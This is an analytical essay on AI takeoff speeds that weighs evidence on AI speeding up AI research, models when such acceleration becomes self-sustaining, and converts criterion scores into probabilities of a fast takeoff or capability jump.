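Nearly all of the gains so far come from AI working for people. KSL quotes METR's report as saying that AI cannot yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. A year earlier, AI could do much less on its own. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a 2025 survey in which staff could completely hand over at most 20% of their work to Claude, mainly tedious tasks.

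In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues directly tested whether agents can do research independently. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the original papers reviewed and rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

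Two papers are a tiny sample, and both developers have since released stronger models. The judges had already answered the questions their own way and may have judged a different approach too harshly, but they were also the people best placed to notice a weak experiment. The outcome is what one would expect from training that mostly rewards checkable work.

The rejection of papers that AI agents produced without human direction is compatible with a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. A researcher with good judgement can test far more ideas than before when agents do all the engineering, even if those agents would produce nothing worth publishing on their own. The rejections are therefore good evidence against AI's ability to do research without human direction, but weak evidence against a large speedup from AI assistance.

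### Label and scores

AI's contribution to AI research gets the label "like neither" because engineers' earlier tools did not write most of the code or take the lead on a quarter of the work. The label would be "like ordinary technology" if AI's contribution had hardly affected the rate of progress, but METR's estimate makes that unlikely, at least at Anthropic.

The score for speed is +1 because METR's central figures imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, and +2 requires at least a doubling. If the all-developer factor of 1.4 is more accurate, attributing 80% of that acceleration to AI gives a factor of only about 1.3. Anthropic's factor could exceed two only if the acceleration were at the high end of the estimates and AI accounted for a large share of it. This score does not double-count the acceleration included in the score for RL on reasoning, which came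 mostly in 2024, because METR measured Anthropic's later speedup against a baseline that starts in March of that year.

The score for jumps is 0 on this evidence, because AI assistance has sped up one company's progress without any sign of a threshold. The score would change only if the acceleration proved self-sustaining.

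## Whether AI-driven acceleration can sustain itself

If AI doubles the pace of progress only once, the next five years will bring ten years of progress at the old rate, but if the pace doubles again every year, they will bring 62. METR's acceleration factor for Anthropic compares one recent year with the period before it, so it is consistent with both scenarios.

Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast, so that each year brings a decade of progress without changing the basic shape of the progress curve. But "intelligence explosion" usually means that the pace of progress keeps rising. In 2013, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much more capable an AI becomes when it uses its existing abilities to improve itself.

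### The simplest condition

Let *A* be how efficiently AI systems turn computing power into useful work, and let *S* be the amount of research effort. A simple model of progress is

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *S*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* describes how much extra effort helps, since doubling *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^*a*. The exponent *b* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, since each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^*b*.

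While people do the research, *S* grows only when companies hire. Once AI does it, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many AI researchers each time efficiency doubles. *S* is then proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*a* − *b*)

Growth therefore speeds up only if *a* is greater than *b*. For example, suppose *b* = 1 and the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months. If *a* = 1.3, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, so the second doubling takes about 9.7 months. If *a* = 0.7, the growth rate falls by the same factor with each doubling, and the second takes about 14.8 months.

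| Time taken | *a* = 0.7 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 14.8 months | 12 months | 9.7 months |
| Fifth doubling | 27.6 months | 12 months | 5.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 78 months | 12 months | 1.8 months |
| All ten doublings | 30 years | 10 years | 4.7 years |

AI does all the research in every column, so full automation alone doesn't guarantee that progress will speed up.

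The equation comes from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones, in which *a* is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Reaching 1.3 would therefore require something besides extra copies, such as AI researchers that become smarter as well as cheaper to run.

### Where the model breaks down

With *a* = 1.3, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 64 months. No real process does this, so the model must fail before then.

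According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the equation leaves out the *generation time*, which is how long it takes an AI system to help build a better one. Improving the software around a model can take seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the current chip-making technology takes decades. In the equation, every improvement feeds back instantly. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit before any given date, so *A* can't reach infinity by then, however large the improvements are. Growth might instead speed up while AI shortens the generations, settle at a fast but steady rate once they can't get any shorter, and then level off near a ceiling set by hardware, algorithms or training data.

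The exponents can also change over time, strengthening or weakening the loop. Measurements over a few years therefore cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens later.

How fast progress appears also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in rating points but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. METR's time horizon could become infinite if a model became perfectly reliable at the kind of task METR uses, though the model might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

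### Measuring the strength of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replace the assumption that *S* is proportional to *A* with quantities that companies could measure. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their definitions because people use it for very different things. They call AI research *automatable* when AI can make improvements as good as those of human researchers, without human help and at the same cost. Acceleration is *self-sustaining* if it continues with no growth in outside inputs. An *intelligence explosion* means that capability goes to infinity in finite time.

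The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that this need not happen if ideas become harder to find or the cycle of machines designing better machines runs short of a necessary input.

Their models use *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. In the version they apply to real data, acceleration is self-sustaining if

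(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The return to research is *a*/*b* in the simple model. The other two terms describe how strongly research effort responds to better algorithms, which is an assumption in the simple model.

The paper calculates the return to research from estimates that efficiency has tripled every year while research inputs have also roughly tripled, which gives ln 3/ln 3 = 1. It calculates the response of capability to efficiency from Epoch's data, in which doubling computing power adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This gives a value of 6.5 for the last term.

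There is almost no direct evidence on the middle term, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The result is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with the productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. Spread over 16 points, that gain is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. This is below the threshold, so the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger.

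With these numbers, the product of the three terms is 0.56, which is like having *a* = 0.56 in the simple model with *b* = 1. If staff and chips stopped growing, each doubling of efficiency would take about 1.35 times as long as the one before.

The result depends heavily on the return to research. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency covers only pretraining, and one estimate for all of training is tenfold a year. At that rate, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, which the loop would already pass. But if training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, the same formula with a tenfold rate predicts a gain of about 24 or 25 ECI points a year, while the actual gain is about 15. A threefold rate predicts 16 to 18 points, so the original 15% threshold seems closer to the truth.

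### Whether METR's later data change the finding

METR published its assessment of Anthropic seven weeks after this paper. Its highest productivity figures, from informal staff polls, roughly doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. A doubling meets the 15% threshold only if the newer model is less than 4.5 ECI points better, which is less than two months of progress at the 28.5 points a year that METR's factor implies for Anthropic. So even these polls don't clearly put the loop above the threshold.

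Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, and efficiency and research effort both triple every year. A new AI tool then doubles research effort once, and effort keeps tripling every year from that higher level. Efficiency grows twice as fast at first, but the easier ideas are used up sooner. After six months, efficiency is growing only 1.4 times as fast as before the tool, and after a year, 1.2 times. Anthropic's acceleration lasted about a year without fading like this, and METR thinks AI's contribution grew during that time. This suggests that AI kept adding to research effort as models improved.

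But METR did not measure what would happen if outside inputs stopped growing. Anthropic kept using more computing power throughout the year, so its experience does not rule out that AI-driven acceleration would slow down without new chips.

METR is also more optimistic about near-term speed than the economics paper. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish likewise says METR thinks development could accelerate further by default. Outsiders can't check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. thezvi says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

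METR's data make it more likely that the feedback loop is getting stronger, but they don't overturn the finding that it was still too weak to sustain itself. Another year of faster progress would not show that the loop can sustain itself either, because the growing supply of chips could also explain the speedup.

### The case for a fast loop

In September 2026, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published the most prominent warning, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The paper has many authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They point out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research. Companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and this workforce would grow as AI improved. They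 think preliminary evidence suggests that this feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, compressing years of progress into months or less.

If research depends equally on labour and experiments, a thousandfold increase in labour with the same chips would make research about 32 times (√1000) as fast, so a month would bring more than two and a half years of progress at the previous pace. But if every project needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, millions of extra researchers would mostly wait for chips.

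Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research is particularly well suited to AI. Patel, a podcaster, used to expect superintelligence to take most of a decade but now expects it by 2030, mainly because AI went so quickly from struggling with school mathematics to solving open problems. He also cites OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of coding agents, which rose among the heaviest tenth of users from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. This is strong evidence that researchers found the agents useful, though it measures an input to research rather than its output.

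Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objected that there is "very little evidence" that AI systems "can ask powerful questions" or open up important new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without that ability. He thinks the ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a correct proof may not help them much with that. An AI company mainly wants a training method that works, even if nobody understands why. Trying thousands of small ideas is therefore more useful to the company than to a mathematician.

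Patel also cites the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as an example. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because several of its ingredients were already known. If so, some major advances in AI needed persistence and wide reading more than a deep new question.

This is a good answer to Ord for small improvements, but it is less convincing for choosing which ideas deserve a large experiment. A computer can check a formal proof without training anything, but testing a training method at full scale can take a large share of a company's chips for weeks. Small tests use less compute but don't always predict what happens at scale, so an AI that proposes ten thousand plausible methods still has to choose a few to test at full scale.

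Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at such choices. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project. Still, AI's research judgement seems to be improving along with its coding.

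### Naam's estimate

Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The figures in the economics paper imply a much smaller shortfall, since the loop would only need to be about 1.8 times as strong to go from 9% to 15%.

Different beliefs about productivity could explain the gap. Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but called it very likely too high. The table repeats their calculation with the lower figures from METR's survey of technical workers, who put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times.

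| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Research effort gained per point | Strength needed, if efficiency triples yearly | Strength needed, if efficiency grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 7.3 times | 3.5 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 3.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 1.8 times | already strong enough |

In the column for yearly tripling, Naam's range corresponds to a productivity gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times. That seems low for Anthropic in late 2026, but it may be right for much of the industry. All the figures are averages since early 2025, so they could understate how strong the loop is now.

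Naam's own evidence includes OpenAI's record of how its models performed on real research tasks in the first seven months of 2026. The models finished, without anyone intervening, 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of around 15 minutes. He estimates from benchmark scores that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should have had the same 80% success rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long.

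Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. Researchers may also interrupt an AI that would eventually have finished. But July's results were about the same as the whole period's, which is surprising if each new model was bringing OpenAI much closer to research without people. The results are less relevant to AI used as an assistant, which can save a researcher hours even if it needs a correction every 15 minutes.

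### Chips, experiments and ideas

Computing power is the most serious limit on the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. Millions of AI researchers would also need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for their experiments.

Faster engineering has so far led to a much smaller speed-up in AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast, but AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Kwa argues that if coding and other research work are strong complements, coding must have become at least 23 times as fast to produce Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, and researchers would spend the time they saved on whatever was still holding them up.

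No one knows how easily extra researchers can make up for missing experiments. Cunningham and colleagues say that an attempt to estimate this from changes in prices was inconclusive. They suggest asking managers how much faster work would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Some new algorithms are also useful only with more training compute. In the most extreme case the paper considers, better algorithms add nothing until training compute increases to match, so the gains from a sudden advance in algorithms would be delayed until new chips were available.

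AI may also help with only part of training. Suppose two steps in training each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If that step comes to need a tenth of the computing power it did before, the total falls to 0.5 + 0.05, or 55% of what it was, a gain of 1.8 times. If it needs only a hundredth, the gain is 1.98 times, and no further improvement to that step can take it past 2. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *growth spurt*. Progress looks like a self-sustaining acceleration for a while, then stalls unless AI starts improving the other step too.

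Similarly, the narrow abilities that improve algorithms could accelerate while broader ones lag, because the loop needs only the narrow ones. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that AI will probably need new methods to learn from less data where answers are hard to check. An accelerating company might then have AI that is excellent at programming but mediocre at management.

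Diminishing returns would matter even without these shortages. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* counts the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas among the sceptics. They estimated their own model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the simple model, that means *b* is above zero, which makes acceleration harder but doesn't rule it out.

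Better AI can also ease the shortage of chips, because it earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that many parts of AI development besides software could form their own loops. When Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops, a weaker software loop can be enough for acceleration. But new chips require factories and power stations, so this kind of growth should be slower than the software loop and easier for outsiders to see.

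### Fast growth without a jump

Crossing the threshold would barely change the pace of progress at first. With *b* = 1 and *a* = 1.01, acceleration is self-sustaining, but the first ten doublings take 116 months instead of the 120 they would take at a constant pace. That difference would be too small to detect in AI benchmarks.

A much stronger loop would be obvious, but it still needn't produce a jump. With *a* = 1.3, doubling times fall from 12 months to 9.7 and then to 7.9, but ability still rises continuously. AI Impacts' threshold for a jump is ten years of progress at the original rate. If a company releases a model every three months, progress has to be 40 times as fast as it was originally for one release to reach that threshold. In this example, that happens less than two months before the curve becomes vertical, where the mathematical model is least believable.

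A jump is more plausible if a lot of research labour arrives at once. In the GovAI scenario, research suddenly becomes 32 times as fast and produces eight years of progress between quarterly releases, which most people would call a jump. However, companies have been handing work to AI over months rather than overnight, and they would need enough chips to run all the new AI researchers. Each training run also takes time.

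### How much the contribution counts

The scores measure only past change, so AI's contribution to AI research should count in full for the speed-up it has already produced. The possibility that the pace will keep rising adds nothing. This criterion therefore keeps its label of "like neither" and its +1 for speed.

The score for jumps stays at 0. The best available calibration puts the loop below the point where it could sustain itself, and METR's newer data don't clearly change that. Even clear evidence that the loop had crossed that point would justify a score of only +1, unless a broad measure also showed a step of at least a year.

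## Adding up the scores for speed and for jumps

The table below collects the labels and scores for all four criteria.

| Criterion | Label | Speed | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration in a few developers | like ordinary technology | 0 | −1 |
| Secrecy and internal use | like neither | 0 | +1 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) on reasoning | like ordinary technology | +1 | 0 |
| AI's contribution to AI research | like neither | +1 | 0 |
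| Total | | +2 | 0 |

None of the four criteria was labelled "like evolution", so the argument from human evolution has little direct support here. For two of them, ordinary technology isn't much of a guide either. The calculation that follows doesn't use these labels.

To turn a total of +2 into a forecast, a forecaster needs a starting probability and a rule for how far each point moves that probability.

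### From points to probabilities

The rule works on odds. Odds of 1 to 3 mean one chance for and three against, or 25%. Each point in favour multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each point against divides them by 1.5:

new odds = starting odds × 1.5^(total score)

probability = new odds / (1 + new odds)

The factor of 1.5 is a judgment. It assumes that a one-point change would happen in, say, 60% of the cases that end in a fast takeoff and 40% of the cases that don't, and we have no past takeoffs to check this against. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, makes a similar point about the risk of AI systems taking control from people. He knows of no reference class that could show whether the risk is 10% or 50%, so any number is somebody's opinion. The arithmetic still rests on opinion, but it splits that opinion into parts that people can dispute separately.

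Here, a jump must reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold on a broad measure of capability at any point before the takeoff ends. A fast takeoff means going from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less than two years. A six-month cutoff would mean lower starting odds for a fast takeoff.

The scores in this example are invented, and each point multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the four criteria score 0, +1, −1 and +1 for jumps, the total is +1, so starting odds of 1 to 3 become 1.5 to 3, and the probability of a jump rises from 25% to 33%. If they score 0, 0, +1 and +2 for speed, the total is +3, which multiplies the odds by 1.5³, or 3.375, and raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 77%. If each point doubled the odds instead, the probabilities would be 40% for a jump and 89% for a fast takeoff.

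### The result with the actual scores

| Forecast | Start | Total score | Result with factor 1.5 | Result with factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, invented scores | 25% | +1 | 33% | 40% |
| Jump, actual scores | 25% | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Fast takeoff, invented scores | 50% | +3 | 77% | 89% |
| Fast takeoff, actual scores | 50% | +2 | 69% | 80% |

A total of 0 for jumps doesn't change anyone's starting estimate, whether it was 80% or 8%, the less selective estimate of how often a technology has a large and robust jump. The total combines one point in favour of jumps, for secrecy, and one point against, for closer competition. The result would be 33% without the point against and 18% without the point in favour.

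The result for speed depends most on the factor chosen. A cautious factor of 1.2 gives 59%. The two speed points also overlap, because RL on reasoning made models good at programming, and programming is a large part of what they contribute to AI research. If the second point followed entirely from the first, they should share a single factor of 1.5, which gives 60%. The true figure on this method is probably between 60% and 69%.

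Equal weights are hard to defend, too. The secrecy point mostly concerns what outsiders can see, so it arguably deserves half weight. The gains from RL on reasoning may turn out to be a one-off boost, so that point could be halved as well. AI's contribution to research should matter more during a takeoff than it does now, so it could count double. With these weights, the totals are +2.5 for speed and −0.5 for jumps, and the probabilities are 73% and 21%. The weights change the results only slightly and add three more debatable choices, so the unweighted figures are good enough.

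### Counting METR's report twice

METR's assessment of Anthropic is relevant to two criteria, secrecy and AI's contribution, because it covers unreleased models and estimates how much AI speeds up the company's research. A reader could easily give secrecy +1 for speed because the unreleased models are improving fast, then give AI's contribution another +1 because AI is the reason. That would count one company's test scores twice, bringing the speed total to +3 and the probability to 77%.

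To check how much the table above relies on a single source, we can remove that source and see how many entries change. Removing METR's assessment would change two of them. The speed point for AI's contribution would then depend on what developers say about themselves, and the jump point for secrecy would lose one of its two reasons, that Anthropic's internal record looked different from its public one. These points are in different columns, so neither forecast counts the assessment twice, but a mistake in METR's data on the unreleased models could affect both.

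METR's review of Anthropic's risk report came out of the same investigation, so its agreement with the assessment confirms very little.

Relying on one evaluator is more of a concern because METR is not fully independent. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a co-author of the assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this and says its updated rules would now require the person to withdraw from the work. METR takes no money from AI developers, but it depends on their permission for access. It is therefore unwise to base half of a table on one report, though none of this shows that the findings are wrong.

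### Treating Anthropic as the industry

METR measured one developer. In mid-November, OpenAI published its own research on the same question, and Mother Jones reports that it contained richer data than METR's public report. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found that its models' rate of improvement had increased only slightly. It still found AI assistance valuable, and many of its employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day.

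The two findings are hard to combine. If OpenAI's "small increase" means a factor of 1.1, which is a guess, and both companies had been gaining 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), OpenAI would gain 16.5 points in a year and Anthropic, at 1.9 times its old rate, would gain 28.5. Had they started level in October 2025, Anthropic would have been 12 points ahead a year later. But their best public models were nearly tied in November 2026. Anthropic may have started behind, or its own index may rise faster than Epoch's.

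A group of companies can also appear to accelerate when none of them has. Todd gives the example of the frontier companies' combined revenue, which, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. In an invented example, one company earns 9 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

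Claims that make this error usually don't name the developer they are based on. A claim that "AI progress has doubled" should be checked against a second developer's findings, and here the second developer found a much smaller increase. Even a small increase earns the +1 for AI's contribution, but the case for that point is weaker than it would be if it rested on METR's report alone. Without the point, the probability of a fast takeoff would be 60%.

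### Fitting the criteria to known results

Someone writing criteria in late 2026 already knows what happened in 2024 and 2025, and RL on reasoning is on the list because it turned out to matter. In the 2021 debate, model size was the obvious thing to track. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the hundredfold growth in parameters from GPT-2 to GPT-3 with the growth of primate brains, which roughly quadrupled in neuron number from monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human. A list of criteria written that year might have included model size but not reasoning.

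The result is suspect because it depends on the starting date, a choice that looked harmless. Starting in mid-2024 would remove the −1 for concentration and raise the probability of a jump from 25% to 33%.

Forecasting models face a similar danger. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, responded to METR's assessment in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4%. When they kept only the model runs that matched METR's figure, the median date for a *superhuman AI researcher* was February 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. When they also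 required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later.

Filtering is reasonable if METR's figure is right, but if the figure is too high, the filter discards the sensible runs and keeps the strange ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 20% chance that the measurement was unreliable, and that an unreliable measurement would show 1.7 or more 30% of the time. If the model is right, a reliable measurement would do so 4% of the time. Given such a result, the chance that the measurement was unreliable is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.032), or about 65%. This calculation assumes the model is right, but the fault may be in the model instead of the measurement. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model and came to no strong conclusion.

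### Reading speed as a jump

If progress doubles in pace, the change belongs only in the speed column. Copying the two speed points into the jump column would raise the total there from 0 to +2, and the probability of a jump from 25% to 43%. A jump that nobody can date is a sign of this double counting, because a jump happens on a particular day, or at least with a particular model, while a faster trend has only a starting point.

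Even the evolution of humans may look sudden partly because of the time scale chosen. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* maps 500 million years of animal evolution onto the history of AI since 1955. On that scale, the seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans correspond to about one year of AI research. The comparison is forced, as the essay itself says. But several models can be released in a year, so a takeoff on that schedule could be continuous even though it would be extremely fast.

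### How three camps would score the same years

People who disagree about takeoff may disagree about the recent evidence, or they may have started from different odds. If each camp is given the same starting odds, any remaining difference comes from how they read the evidence. None of the people listed below has published such scores, so the entries are inferred from their writing.

| Criterion (speed, jumps) | Expect a jump | Expect fast, continuous change | Expect ordinary diffusion |
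|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Secrecy and internal use | 0, +1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| RL on reasoning | +1, +1 | +1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| AI's contribution | +1, +1 | +1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Total | +2, +3 | +2, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Fast takeoff, from 50% | 69% | 69% | 50% |
| Jump, from 25% | 53% | 18% | 18% |

Yudkowsky is the best-known member of the first camp. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with him, has similar expectations and calls an abrupt spread of ability across many fields a "sharp left turn". Yudkowsky denies that an earlier system with most of the same ideas would have most of the effect, so close competition would not reassure him. He could take the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 as a sign that training on checkable problems produces ability in other fields, much as selection for making handaxes eventually gave humans the ability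 to do nuclear physics.

On AI's contribution, Yudkowsky would object to extending any trend that assumes human researchers. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected transistor density to keep doubling every year and a half even after superintelligence. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Yudkowsky asked why minds running a million times as fast as people would still need a year and a half. On this view, the slowness of human thought has kept progress smooth, and it now matters less each year. The scoring rules allow a point for this only if there is evidence of a threshold, and he would probably object that this means waiting for an intelligence explosion before predicting one.

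Part of his case, however, would count as speed under the definitions used here. The same essay illustrates his view with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Hardly anyone notices the year it goes from 5 to 15, but the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms everything, even though the rate of improvement hasn't changed. This version of his view doesn't require a jump in capability, so smooth benchmark scores are not evidence against it.

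Christiano and the AI Futures Project are the second camp. Christiano argued against Yudkowsky that AI that is mediocre at improving AI would come before AI that is great at it. That fits 2024 to 2026 well, since AI assistance seems to have helped a little at first and then more. Christiano expects secrets to leak, as do Lifland and colleagues, because they think China could steal a frontier model or the recipe for training it. Secrecy therefore gets no jump point in their column.

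Their urgency comes from extrapolation, which earns no points here, and relies on a precedent that was not very smooth. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's argument that AI brought more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had. He asks what would happen if machine learning advanced as quickly, though he grants that the field is messier and more limited by computing power. A decade of algorithmic advances in one month would come close to a jump. Anyone who thinks that outcome is likely has moved some way towards the first camp, whatever they expect of the underlying ability.

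The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor represent the third camp. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the effects of AI depend on how quickly people and organisations adopt it, and that adoption of earlier general-purpose technologies took decades. Faster progress on benchmarks counts little against this view, so their column has zeros for speed.

The most relevant new evidence for them is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. He attributes the gap to tests that a computer can mark, which favour tidy tasks over messy real work. This is a good reason to discount benchmark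 trends, though it applies less to a company whose AI mainly has to write code and run experiments.

The first two camps get the same result for speed, so they disagree about jumps. For the third camp, the starting odds matter more than the entries. For example, someone who started with a 5% chance of a fast takeoff and accepted both speed points would end at about 11%.

### How forecasters moved in 2026

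Most published forecasts are about when AI will reach some level, not how quickly it will improve after passing human ability. An earlier date doesn't by itself mean a faster takeoff. But the two were closely connected in 2026, because forecasters changed their dates mainly based on how much AI was speeding up AI research.

The AI Futures Project began the year with longer forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model*, from December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and forecast "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

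Press reports made the delay look bigger than it was. According to Longterm Wiki, the group complained that newspapers had compared its old *modal* year, the most likely one, with a new median. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year and still put most of the probability on later years. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their forecasts as only slightly shorter.

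METR's November assessment then contradicted the assumption that had made the forecasts longer. All contributors to the group's November update now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given that an even chance before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The contributors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

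They name METR's report as their biggest single source, and they gave it far more weight than it gets here. If their old model gave the result a 4% chance and a rival model gave it 30%, the result multiplies the odds on the rival by 7.5. Each point in the table multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the result would be worth about five points instead of the one it gets.

Their update contains several simpler extrapolations, most of which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement counts for less because the extrapolations draw on overlapping evidence: METR's estimate, staff reports of their own productivity, and Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does. The November forecasts also can't serve as independent support for the +1 on AI's contribution, because that point and the forecasts largely come from the same report.

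Christiano's public position also became more alarming. In *Paul Christiano*, a mid-November interview with Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow. thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano could have described nearly the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. The timing matters for his old definition of a slow takeoff, which requires world output to double over four years first. Output is growing much more slowly than that, so if superintelligence arrived within a year and soon doubled the economy, the takeoff would be fast by his definition.

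Other people changed their forecasts partly because he had. The Swedish mathematician Häggström had already begun thinking in months instead of years, and writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that the interview added to this. Patel himself had come to expect superintelligence by 2030 a few days before the interview. When a reader objected that AI at the reader's own job looked nothing like this, Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. His change of mind was about AI research, where he thinks the missing abilities matter less.

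Some people hardly changed their views. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that others are overreacting. He made only small changes in November because he had already believed what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own pace. The AI researcher Ege Erdil remains much more doubtful than Kokotajlo. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo gives the same explosion more than 50%. The two men agreed that this was not a huge difference, but going from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by four. That is about three and a half points if each point multiplies the odds by 1.5, while all the evidence in the table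 adds up to two points.

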